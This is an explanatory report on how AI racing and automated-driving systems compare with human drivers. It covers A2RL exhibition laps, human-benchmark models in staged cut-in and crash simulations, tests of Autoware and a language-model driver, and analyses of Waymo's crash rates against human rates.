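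After these and other improvements, including a larger neural network, GT Sophy won the October rematch 104–52. At Sarthe, its cars still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. One of its cars started first, collided with a human driver at the first chicane and dropped to last, but recovered to win.

### Tyres, grip and sensors on a real circuit

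The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) races full-size driverless cars. In April 2024, it held its first public contest between one of them and Daniil Kvyat, a former Formula 1 driver, at the Yas Marina Circuit, and Kvyat was about ten seconds faster. Autosport reported that the league's chief has mentioned a gap of three to four minutes, but Kvyat linked a gap of minutes to the start of development. A later contest at Suzuka in Japan ended early when the driverless car crashed on the formation lap.

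In the latest contest, on 15 November 2025, Kvyat competed against a car programmed by a team from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Wilde (2025), in *Year 2 for the A2RL brings the wow factor to autonomous racing*, gives Kvyat's best lap as 57.57 seconds and the car's as 59.15, a difference of 1.58 seconds, or 2.7%. Semafor's *AI race cars are catching up to human drivers* (2025) also contrasts this with the ten-second gap of a year earlier. The improvement is large, but it may be smaller than those figures suggest because the 2025 event used a shortened version of the circuit (A2RL, 2025), and the same difference in skill produces a smaller gap in seconds on a shorter lap.

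The driverless car finished first only because it had a ten-second head start. Based on their best laps, Kvyat would have closed that gap in just over six of the ten laps, but GPblog's *Ex F1 driver faced off against AI car in man vs machine* reports that he stayed behind because the run was an exhibition with no overtaking. Kvyat is the league's development driver, and his advice had helped engineers improve the cars.

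Markus Lienkamp, head of the TUM team, pointed out that Formula 1 drivers can qualify with a lap up to 7% slower than the fastest (Khaleej Times, *Human vs AI at Yas Marina*, 2025). That comparison favors the software, because Formula 1's margin has to allow for slower cars as well as slower drivers, while Kvyat and the program drove the same type of car.

The result also depends on which human driver is chosen. *Autonomous racer beats human driver benchmark lap at A2RL Season 2 qualification* (Awan, 2025) describes a lap of 58.87 seconds by a car from another team, Unimore, which beat a professional driver's 59.20. But the professional set that time on laps meant for collecting data, and Kvyat went 1.63 seconds faster the next month.

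Real tyres are one reason why the software has not repeated its in-game success on real tracks. Their grip changes with temperature, wear and rain, and is lower when they are cold. A2RL (2025) says humans have clear strengths in the opening laps, when feeling what the tyres are doing matters most. GT Sophy received exact data on every tyre, much of which a real car has to estimate. Even in the game, Fuchs and colleagues' program ran wide at the three sharpest bends when they reduced the grip without retraining the program.

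A real car also must work out from its sensors where it is and what the other cars are doing. Any error in these estimates affects when it brakes and steers. Wurman and colleagues note that near the limit of grip, even a small error in the program's model of the car can be catastrophic.

Engineers also get much less practice with real cars. *A2RL holds Europe's first multi-car autonomous race at Imola* (Awan, 2026) reports that the five teams had nine days of track testing before the Imola race in September 2026, and together completed only 38 laps with wet-weather equipment. The teams did much of their other preparation in simulators. Maher (2026) wrote that month, in *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit*, that the cars were still a few seconds slower than human drivers.

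### From a race track to traffic

A fast lap is strong evidence that software can control a car near the limit of its grip, a skill that could help in an emergency swerve. The speed advantage would barely shorten an ordinary journey. The Audi beat the fastest player on the first track by 0.2%, which would save less than four seconds on a half-hour trip, and speed limits and other traffic would usually prevent even that.

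When Fuchs and colleagues moved their trained program to a different track, it got stuck in a hairpin bend and could not finish. In a less powerful car, it sometimes overshot sharp corners. Fast laps on a practised track therefore do not show that the software could drive somewhere unfamiliar. Road drivers cannot practise every route for thousands of hours, and they also meet pedestrians, junctions and people who do not follow the rules.

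The real races also produced rear-end collisions, a familiar type of road crash. In the November 2025 final, Unimore's car ran into the back of a slower car while trying to lap it. At Imola, a technical fault slowed Unimore's car, and the car following less than a second behind drove into it. Racing cars follow this closely on purpose, while road cars can leave more room. Unimore's team head said that even a human racing driver could not have avoided the collision in the final, but nobody has tested this with human drivers in the same situation.

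## 2021 to 2026: automated systems against human benchmarks in staged conflicts

Regulators and manufacturers of road cars also have to judge whether a human driver could have avoided a crash. Since 2021, several research groups have tested automated systems and human benchmarks in the same staged conflicts, mostly in computer simulation. Waymo's driverless system did slightly better than a model of an attentive driver. Autoware, an open-source driving program, crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as people do.

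### Which human?

Suppose an automated car crashes in 5% of cut-ins of a certain kind, while average drivers crash in 8%, attentive drivers in 4%, and an ideal driver who never looks away in 1%. The car would do better than the average drivers but worse than the attentive and ideal ones.

A benchmark based on the average driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A system that beats this benchmark would reduce crashes if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, which safety researchers call a positive risk balance. But it could do so just by eliminating drunk driving, and still hit a pedestrian whom almost any alert driver would have avoided. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, notes that matching the average may therefore not be good enough, and that others have proposed attentive, skilled or "competent and careful" drivers as the benchmark instead.

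A benchmark can also represent one driver or a whole population. A single model driver with a fixed reaction time provides a simple test of whether the automated car avoids the crashes that the model avoids. Researchers can use a population of model drivers, some cautious and some aggressive, to estimate how many crashes and injuries the automated system would prevent.

### The limit of human avoidance

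A German simulator experiment published in 2021 tested 52 real drivers, aged 20 to 76, instead of modelling them. Each driver faced 60 cut-ins. They travelled at 130 km/h in the left lane of a motorway, passing a line of cars and trucks at 80 km/h, and in every trial one of those cars pulled out in front of them. The researchers had told them to expect critical encounters and to hold their lane and speed until one occurred.

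The researchers varied how close the other car was when it moved out. They used six values of time to collision from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, measured when the other car was halfway between the lanes. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, these values correspond to gaps of about 7 to 21 metres. Each participant experienced each value ten times, in random order.

The method comes from experiments on the senses. To find the quietest tone a person can hear, a researcher plays tones of different volumes and looks for the volume at which the person hears half of them. Here, the limit of human performance is the time to collision at which drivers crash half the time. The researchers found it by logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to outcomes that can only be yes or no:

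probability of collision = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k × (T − L)))

T is the time to collision and L is the limit. When T equals L, the exponent is zero, so the probability is 50%. The constant k sets how steeply the risk falls as the gap grows.

The limit was 0.72 seconds for the best tenth of participants and 1.09 seconds for the worst tenth, equivalent to gaps of about 10 and 15 metres. Collisions became rare only at 1.3 and 1.5 seconds. Neither age nor annual mileage made a significant difference. The best and worst groups contained only seven and six people, and the researchers chose them by their results in the same trials, so luck probably exaggerates the difference between the groups.

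The best participants came close to the physical limit of braking. To avoid a collision after a cut-in at 0.72 seconds, a driver who starts braking at the moment of measurement and does not steer must slow at 9.6 metres per second squared. Good tyres on a dry road can provide about that much at most. A cut-in at 0.5 seconds would require 13.9 metres per second squared, which ordinary tyres cannot provide. An automated car could therefore do much better than these participants only by recognising the lane change earlier or by steering.

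Participants pressed the brake an average of 0.27 seconds after the other car touched the lane marking, whereas drivers usually take 1.25 to 1.5 seconds to brake for something unexpected. These participants knew that a car would pull out, and they crashed less as the session went on. The curve therefore shows prepared drivers at their best, which the researchers considered an advantage because it sets a higher standard for automated cars. The curve would poorly predict how ordinary drivers respond to a surprise.

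### Placing an automated car on the curve

A researcher could compare an automated car with these drivers by running its software through the same cut-ins and fitting the same kind of curve. Software with a limit of 0.65 seconds would do better than the best tenth of participants, and software with a limit of 1.2 seconds would do worse than the worst tenth.

However, comparing only the limits can be misleading. The following table uses invented curves. The drivers have a limit of 0.9 seconds and a steep curve (k = 10), while the software has a better limit of 0.8 seconds but a flatter curve (k = 5).

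| Time to collision | Drivers crash | Software crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 88% | 62% |
| 0.9 s | 50% | 38% |
| 1.1 s | 12% | 18% |
| 1.3 s | 1.8% | 7.6% |
| 1.5 s | 0.2% | 2.9% |

The software does better in the hardest cut-ins but crashes about 12 times as often in the easiest. A program that brakes very well but occasionally fails to detect a car could produce such a curve. The easiest cut-ins matter more in traffic because the hardest are very rare. The German researchers inferred from recordings of everyday driving that 1.7 seconds was about as critical as normal cut-ins get. They acknowledged that defining the limit at 50% is debatable, and suggested comparing whole curves as an alternative.

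### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

Repeating such an experiment for every kind of conflict would take many participants, so regulators use model drivers. UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems for motorways, requires these systems to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could. An annex describes two models of that driver as guidance on which crashes are preventable. The models cover cut-ins, a lead car that brakes, and a lead car that changes lanes, revealing a slower one. Both models can brake but not steer.

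The first model comes from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. It ignores the other car until that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to apply the brakes.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and reaches its full braking of 7.6 metres per second squared in 0.6 seconds.

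In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues trace the 0.4 seconds to experiments with people and the 0.75 seconds to a standard that Japanese police and courts use.

The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts whether the two cars' paths will meet and rates the danger on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, instead of using a fixed threshold. It brakes in proportion to that rating, at up to 4 metres per second squared while a risk is developing and up to 6 when a crash is imminent.

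The first model is much slower than the participants in the 2021 experiment. In those cut-ins, the other car took about 0.6 seconds to move from the edge of the 0.375-metre zone to the halfway point between the lanes. The model would therefore start braking about half a second after the researchers measured time to collision. By a rough calculation, it could avoid a crash only if the time to collision was at least 1.7 seconds. It would crash in all six versions of the cut-in, including the two in which participants hardly ever crashed. Most of the difference is due to preparation, since the model allows 1.15 seconds for perceiving and reacting. Even so, a manufacturer could use one standard to call a crash unavoidable when the other standard would count it as avoidable.

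### The models tested on real near-crashes

A fairer test compares the models with drivers who were not expecting trouble. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) uses 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each near-crash, a slower car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked hard enough to avoid it.

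The researchers reconstructed the cars' movements from video. They then removed the volunteer's braking, so that the car kept a constant speed, and used each model to set when and how hard to brake. Researchers call this a counterfactual simulation because it shows what would have happened with a different driver.

| Response | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the volunteer | 7 | 28 |
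| Braked later without crashing | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

The first model was typically half a second later than the volunteers, and the Fuzzy Safety Model 0.7 seconds earlier. The first model did not brake in four events, none of which ended in a crash. Only 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash without braking, and the first model failed to prevent three of those crashes.

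Three crashes are weak evidence that the model is worse than people, because the volunteers had by definition avoided all of them. The consistent differences in timing are stronger evidence, because they would be very unlikely to occur by chance. About 63% of the volunteers braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, but the first model did so in only 35% of the events where it braked.

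Olleja and colleagues attribute the late braking to the fact that the model does not account for urgency. It always brakes 1.15 seconds after the other car reaches a certain position, however fast that car is moving sideways. The sideways movement was fast in all three crashes. The Fuzzy Safety Model had the opposite problem of braking too early. It braked more than two seconds before the volunteer in five events, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

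It is unclear whether the volunteers were competent and careful drivers. Two-thirds were under 35, and the researchers think the group was average or slightly less safe than average. If so, a model of a competent driver should brake earlier than they did. But the sample left out distracted drivers, who would have made the human responses slower.

A benchmark that reacts too slowly could lead a regulator to approve a car that crashes where people would not, while one that is too cautious could be unfair to manufacturers. If a car in the next lane wobbles, straightens up and then swerves across two seconds later, the Fuzzy Safety Model might already have slowed for the wobble and so avoid a crash that no ordinary driver could prevent. A manufacturer that copied its behaviour might also build a car that brakes unnecessarily, annoying passengers and surprising the driver behind.

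### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a different benchmark called NIEON, which represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. It bases the driver's response on surprise instead of a fixed delay. The simulated driver starts with expectations about other road users, such as that a car in the next lane will stay there, then revises them and responds as the car's movements contradict them. A sharp swerve contradicts the expectation faster than a slow drift, so the response can depend on how the conflict develops.

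Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared this model with Waymo's software in 16 simulated conflicts. They based the conflicts on ten years of fatal crashes in the part of Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo's system can operate. In each conflict, another road user did something dangerous, and the software and the model took turns as the driver who had to respond.

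| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Collisions remaining | 4 | 6 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

In every conflict, the software's serious injury risk was no higher than the model's, so the software must have avoided the same ten collisions as the model, plus two more. Collision avoidance differed in only those two conflicts, and two conflicts would both favor the same side half the time even if neither the software nor the model were better (p = 0.5).

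The injury figures show a larger gap because they also reflect collisions that became less severe. NIEON reduced the severity of five of its six remaining collisions. The software left 7% of the original injury risk, less than half the 16% that NIEON left. This is better evidence than the count of collisions, but it comes from only 16 conflicts, and a few severe ones could account for much of the difference.

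NIEON is a demanding standard because it assumes constant attention, which Scanlon and colleagues point out no real driver maintains. Matching it therefore implies doing better than a population that includes distracted and drunk drivers. But the model is not an ideal driver, and a better one might have avoided some of its six crashes.

Scanlon and colleagues started each simulation once the conflict had begun, so their test does not measure how well the software avoids getting into conflicts.

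Waymo has a commercial interest in the outcome and developed both the software and the benchmark. Its researchers had to make many choices when they reconstructed the crashes and modelled the human response. Outsiders cannot easily rerun the simulations with different assumptions because the software is proprietary. A lead of two conflicts could depend on such choices, though this does not show that the result is wrong. Waymo's crash record in traffic provides a separate test.

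### A driving test for Autoware

Results from Waymo do not apply to automated cars in general. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested Autoware at the University of Michigan without relying on its developers' evaluations. The first part resembled a driving test, with 14 simulated situations such as a car turning across the road or a pedestrian stepping out.

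The researchers produced many versions of each situation and ranked them by how hard a car would have to brake. For cut-ins, they compared the required braking with 11,701 real examples. A version counted as high-risk if fewer than 1% of human drivers in those examples had braked that hard, and the researchers discarded versions that required more braking than any driver had managed. They ran every version three times, and a car that collided in any run failed that version and therefore the whole situation.

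Autoware passed six of the 14 situations. The table shows some of the results.

| Situation | Versions | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 40 | 40 |
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 50 | 50 |
| Car cutting in | 46 | 32 |
| Another car merging into a roundabout | 74 | 19 |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 33 | 7 |
| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 51 | 0 |
| All 14 situations | 723 | 499 |

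Autoware passed 69% of the individual versions, so it looks worse under the strict rule than when each version is counted separately. But some of its failures were in easy versions. In one, a pedestrian began to cross 14.7 metres ahead. Autoware did not brake until it was very close, then braked at no more than 2.5 metres per second squared, about a third of the maximum in the UN's first model, and hit the pedestrian. In another, it reacted within a second to a car turning across its path, but its braking reached only 3 metres per second squared when it needed more than 4.3.

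### Estimating crashes per mile

A list of passes and failures gives no crash rate, because it does not show how often each situation arises. For the second part of the test, Liu and colleagues had Autoware drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with traffic lights, roundabouts and other cars. At the human crash rate, an average of about 330,000 miles would pass between crashes. To save time, the researchers made the other cars behave dangerously more often than real ones do, then corrected for this by giving each crash a weight:

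weight = probability of the events in real traffic ÷ probability of the events in the test

If the test makes a dangerous cut-in 100 times as common as it really is, each resulting crash counts as one-hundredth of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, estimates the crash rate in ordinary traffic by dividing the weighted total by the distance driven.

Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of 3.00 per million miles for human drivers in Michigan. The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to Autoware, because official crash records miss many minor bumps that a simulator counts. Some crashes also happened when another driver forced their way into a roundabout although Autoware had priority. Neither problem is likely to explain more than a small part of the difference.

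The laps also revealed faults that nobody had thought to test for. If another car edged into a small roundabout at the wrong moment, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. The researchers reported this fault to the developers, who fixed it. At a junction, Autoware stopped at a green light to let through a car facing a red one, because its predictions ignored traffic lights.

Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. They also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving on a test track in ten versions of two situations, using a dummy car and a dummy child on remote-controlled platforms. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten, which is encouraging, but ten trials show little about how often it would fail.

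### Crashes that the careful driver avoids

Tran and colleagues used the Japanese careful-driver model to separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones, because a crash in a hard enough test may not be the software's fault. The model had the same reaction delays and braking limit as in the UN regulation. They studied two conflicts with oncoming traffic. In one, a car makes a U-turn across the automated car's path. In the other, an oncoming car swerves around an obstacle and briefly enters the automated car's lane.

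The researchers simulated the model driver at many speeds and distances to find the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes. For example, if the automated car is travelling at 20 km/h and the other car makes its U-turn at 10 km/h, the model driver crashes when the turn begins 15 metres away but not at 16 metres. They then tested software in conflicts that the model driver could only just avoid, running each one three times.

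The researchers tested Autoware, a version of it with an added emergency brake, and six programs that had learned to drive from data. Three of the learned programs could not go faster than about 18 km/h, so the researchers tested all six at 14 km/h. They also tested Autoware at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

| System | Crashes in U-turn conflicts | Crashes in swerve conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 9 of 72 | 44 of 72 |
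| Autoware with emergency brake | 0 of 30 | 3 of 72 |
| Six learned programs together | 31 of 72 | 89 of 108 |

In total, 176 of 426 runs ended in a crash that the model driver would have avoided. The researchers chose conflicts that left almost no margin, so these results do not show how often the systems would crash in ordinary U-turns and swerves.

No system was best in every type of conflict, and whether LAV or Autoware did better depended on the manoeuvre. LAV, a learned program, had no collisions in its 18 swerve conflicts but crashed in all six U-turn conflicts when it was in the lane further from the oncoming traffic. At the same speed, Autoware had no collisions in the U-turn conflicts but crashed in five of 18 swerve conflicts.

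Autoware usually detected the other car's position fairly accurately but predicted its path incorrectly. In one U-turn crash, it predicted 1.7 seconds before impact that the car would continue diagonally off the road, and did not correct the prediction until a second later. The added emergency brake used the same detections but simply braked whenever the estimated time to collision fell below two seconds. Its success suggests that Autoware often had enough information to avoid the crash. But every run contained a real conflict, so the experiment does not show how often the extra brake would stop the car unnecessarily.

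The benchmark also has weaknesses, because no people drove in these conflicts and the model driver cannot steer away. In cut-ins, its fixed reaction delay made it respond more slowly than the SHRP2 volunteers. If it is also slower than people to respond to oncoming traffic, people could avoid some of the crashes that the benchmark classes as unavoidable, and software that failed to avoid them would be wrongly excused.

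### A language model scored on a human's drives

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *GUARDAD*, included a real person in their comparison. They tested DriveLM, a language model that takes camera images and written instructions and outputs a driving action, both alone and with a safety layer called GuardAD. The layer tracks nearby road users over several moments, checks each proposed action against safety rules, and prompts the model to revise the action if it breaks one.

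In the test, a simulated pedestrian suddenly ran into the car's lane. One experienced driver faced this 20 times, using the controls of a real vehicle connected to the simulator. The driver hit the pedestrian in 7 trials (35%), DriveLM in 13 (65%) and DriveLM with the safety layer in 8 (40%).

However, Zhang and colleagues gave the model recordings of what the human driver saw, so the software never drove in this test. They counted a crash if neither the model nor the safety layer called for a stop in the 2.5 seconds before the moment they had marked as the collision. A call to stop just before impact would count as a success, even though the car could not have stopped in time. A model that tried to slow down much earlier would get no benefit, because the recording would continue at the human driver's speed.

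The scoring also does not account for decision time. In a separate measurement on a powerful server, DriveLM with the safety layer took an average of 1.77 seconds to reach a decision, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 25 metres.

When DriveLM controlled the car in another simulation, it successfully completed 8.5% of its routes on its own and 12.3% with the safety layer. The safety layer helped in both tests, but with so few routes completed, the 40% figure is not evidence that the software drives almost as well as a person.

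The sample is also so small that the difference between 7 and 13 crashes out of 20 could be due to chance, even if the trials were independent (p = 0.11). All the human trials came from one driver, who knew after the first few what the pedestrian would do, so the 35% crash rate can't be generalized to other drivers.

### Which conflicts to stage

The choice of conflicts affects the result as much as the choice of human. The volunteers in the SHRP2 near-crashes avoided all 38 collisions, while the drivers in the Chandler crashes avoided none. Olleja and colleagues selected only near-crashes and Scanlon and colleagues selected only fatal crashes, so the difference is not evidence that the Chandler drivers were worse. In both cases, a model driver is a more useful comparison than the people who were there, because the selection determined their outcomes.

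Unavoidable conflicts can also distort a comparison, because even a perfect driver fails them, and including many of them can make a safe system look much like a reckless one. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* by calculating, before staging a conflict, whether a safe response exists given the car's braking and acceleration. At a junction, for example, they had the approaching car travel at the speed limit and put a stationary car just beyond the crossing. They then set the distances so that the automated car barely had room either to stop or to get across, which made any crash the software's fault.

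Li and colleagues compared this method with the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking based on long simulated drives, and found that the results for the same four programs differed greatly. The Leaderboard does not separate crashes that the software could have avoided from those it could not, and it exposed fewer of the dangers that arise in critical situations. But Li and colleagues did not design the short tests to represent ordinary traffic, so the tests cannot show how often a program would crash on a typical journey.

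A test based only on records of human crashes would also miss some of the dangers that automated cars create. Autoware, for example, stopped on a green light for a car that was waiting at a red one. People seldom do this, so those records contain few conflicts that begin this way.

### Checking the simulation

The accuracy of a simulated comparison depends on how well it models the human driver, the traffic and the car. In *Towards Modeling Driver Performance within Crash-Relevant Scenarios*, Weber, Eckstein and colleagues describe one way to check the human model. They had 24 people in a driving simulator encounter a vehicle crossing from the right, and recorded whether each person braked or steered, how soon and how hard. They used these measurements to set up a model driver, then simulated the same conflict with it and found a crash frequency similar to that of the human drivers.

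This shows that the model can reproduce the experiment it was built on, which is a necessary but easy check. A harder test would be to predict crashes in a conflict not used to build it. Weber and colleagues also warn that their participants' ages make the numbers unsuitable as a general standard, and that covering every relevant conflict this way would take enormous effort.

In crossing conflicts, drivers often swerve in the direction the other vehicle is moving, apparently by reflex, when braking or steering behind it would give them a better chance of avoiding a collision. A model driver that only brakes in a straight line cannot make this mistake, so it might set a higher standard than real people reach in these conflicts.

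Researchers often create extra test crashes by altering recordings of near-crashes or ordinary driving, for instance by delaying the driver's response. Olleja found that crashes generated this way can differ substantially from real ones. They tended to be less severe, and using them led to inaccurate estimates of how much a safety system would help.

Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic by filling the town with model human drivers and counting crashes. The rate was 2.93 per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types was similar to Ann Arbor's. They had no real measurements of traffic density, speeds or waiting times to compare with the simulation. The crash comparison also covers only how the model drivers behave around one another. Real people might react differently to a car that stops without warning in a roundabout.

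The software can behave differently when the same test is repeated. In one of Tran and colleagues' U-turn conflicts, Autoware avoided the crash in one run and crashed in the other two, although the speeds and distances were identical. With three runs per conflict, a system that crashes in 20% of runs would still avoid a crash in all three about half the time.

Simulation also simplifies tyres and brakes, so Liu and colleagues put Autoware in a real Lincoln at the university's test track. They wanted to show that their tests could work with real vehicles, but lacked the resources to measure whether Autoware crashes as often on the track as in the simulator.

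## 2023 to 2026: crash records of driverless cars test the predictions

Driverless taxis have driven enough miles on public roads for researchers to compare their crash rate directly with that of human drivers. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, reported that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. But the result depends heavily on which crashes researchers count. In 2015, when Waymo was still Google's self-driving car project, two researchers calculated that test cars, nearly all of them Google's, crashed more than twice as often as human drivers.

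### Counting the same kind of crash

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies that run automated cars to report crashes that most drivers would not. Until June 2025, the rules covered almost any physical contact. More than half of all crashes in the United States in 2019 were not reported to the police, including about a third of those that injured someone. A simple comparison would therefore count almost every scrape involving an automated car but miss many of the less serious human crashes.

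In *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this by reading the companies' descriptions of what happened. Removing duplicates from the 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 left 977 separate incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, involved a car that a person was driving, or were not crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two more had no usable description.

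For each of the remaining 736 crashes, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. A light knock can break a sensor and leave the car needing a tow. The researchers always treated a crash as reportable if an airbag inflated, but usually did not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed any disagreements. They judged 80 crashes reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups.

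The 736 crashes came from several companies, but only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a rate, so the 68% figure applies only to Waymo. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 reportable crashes in driverless cars, but without its mileage there is no way to tell whether that is a good record or a bad one.

For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues took police-reported crashes from state databases and mileage from the Federal Highway Administration, using the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where Waymo's cars were operating. Those cars did not yet carry passengers on motorways, so the researchers removed motorway crashes and miles from the human figures. They could not match the time of day or the weather.

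### Results by city and type of crash

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers had about 900,000 in 222 billion miles.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
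| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The Austin result means very little, because two crashes in that distance are compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. In San Francisco, the reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 58%.

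The Waymo and human miles are also least comparable in San Francisco. Waymo's cars stayed mostly within the city, while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Crash rates are usually higher in dense districts, so the study may understate Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

The overall human rate mostly reflects Los Angeles and Phoenix, where people drove the most miles, but Waymo did most of its driving in Phoenix and San Francisco. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives 3.84 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 67% lower.

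The size of the difference varies greatly with the type of crash:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% |
| Hitting or being hit at an angle | 0.46 | 1.18 | −61% |
| Involving no other vehicle | 0.08 | 0.54 | −85% |
| Injuring someone | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

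In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh said that Waymo's cars do not get distracted or drunk and, as far as the institute knows, do not speed. That would explain why they so rarely run into the car ahead or leave the road, although the study did not test the causes.

The injury figure is less certain than the total. Waymo's cars had nobody inside in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Reports on another seven crashes were unclear about whether anyone was injured. If someone was injured in each of those seven, the reduction would be 72% instead of 81%.

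None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but this is weak evidence because human drivers would average about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time.

### How much depends on the researchers' judgement

Whether a reasonable person would call the police after a crash is a matter of opinion, and that judgment affects the crash rate. Teoh and colleagues were sure about only 25 of the 64 crashes. Counting only those 25 would put Waymo's crash rate 88% below that of human drivers.

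Undercounting Waymo's reportable crashes would change the conclusion only if the error were very large. The researchers judged another 308 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars too minor to report. Waymo would need about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, which would mean the researchers were wrong about 139 of those 308.

The researchers compared their judgements with signs of police involvement in the companies' reports. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest, and concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. The percentages do not support that conclusion. There were signs of police involvement in about 92 of the 577 minor crashes and in about 180 crashes across all three groups, more than the 159 that the researchers counted.

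Some people may have called the police only because the car had no driver. If every crash with police involvement were counted, and the same percentages applied to Waymo's driverless cars, they would have about 82 crashes instead of 64. Their crash rate would still be roughly 60% below that of human drivers.

Both the mileage and the crash descriptions come from Waymo, which makes their accuracy harder to check. Nearly all the descriptions the researchers read, from every company, had some information redacted. NHTSA can investigate a company whose reports look inconsistent, which gives Waymo a reason to report accurately.

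### The 2015 figures that pointed the other way

Schoettle and Sivak (2015), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, reported 9.1 crashes per million miles for self-driving vehicles and 4.1 for conventional ones. The self-driving rate came from 11 crashes in 1.2 million miles. Google's test cars, which had a person ready to take over, drove 99% of that distance.

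The human figure is almost the same as the 4.06 in the IIHS study, but only by coincidence. Schoettle and Sivak used crashes from the whole country, including motorways, and raised the police-reported rate from 1.9 to 4.1 per million miles to allow for unreported crashes. The IIHS figure covers four urban areas, excluding their motorways, and is not adjusted for unreported crashes.

The two studies also count collisions differently. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. An automated car that drives 100 miles and then collides with a human-driven car also has one crash in 100 miles. If researchers count crashes for people but crashed vehicles for the automated fleet, the automated car will look twice as dangerous.

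Schoettle and Sivak's comparison has this flaw, which Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues consider serious enough to invalidate a comparison (*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, 2023). They work for Waymo, which benefits from the correction, but the arithmetic is sound. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve an average of 1.8 vehicles. If unreported crashes involve as many, the human rate rises from 4.1 to about 7.3. At that rate, 1.2 million miles would produce 11 or more crashes 28% of the time, so chance could easily explain the remaining difference.

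Schoettle and Sivak qualified their result by noting that the confidence intervals overlapped, the cars had avoided snow and other difficult conditions, and the self-driving car was not at fault in any of the 11 crashes. Schoettle told Government Technology that the margin of error was still "pretty large".

Three months later, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute reached the opposite conclusion in a study that Google had commissioned. The institute adjusted the data for unreported crashes and took severity into account, according to Insurance Journal's *Crash Rates Lower for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). In 2017, Teoh and Kidd used crash descriptions to judge which of the Google cars' crashes human drivers would have had to report. They found that the rate of these crashes was 64% below the rate for human drivers.

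The IIHS data can produce either result. The last row of this table includes all 372 crashes, however minor, that Waymo's driverless cars had on public roads.

| Analysis | Automated cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Schoettle and Sivak, every reported contact | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| Virginia Tech, adjusted for reporting and severity | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Teoh and colleagues, reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 |
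| Teoh and colleagues' data, all Waymo crashes | 7.4 | 4.06 |

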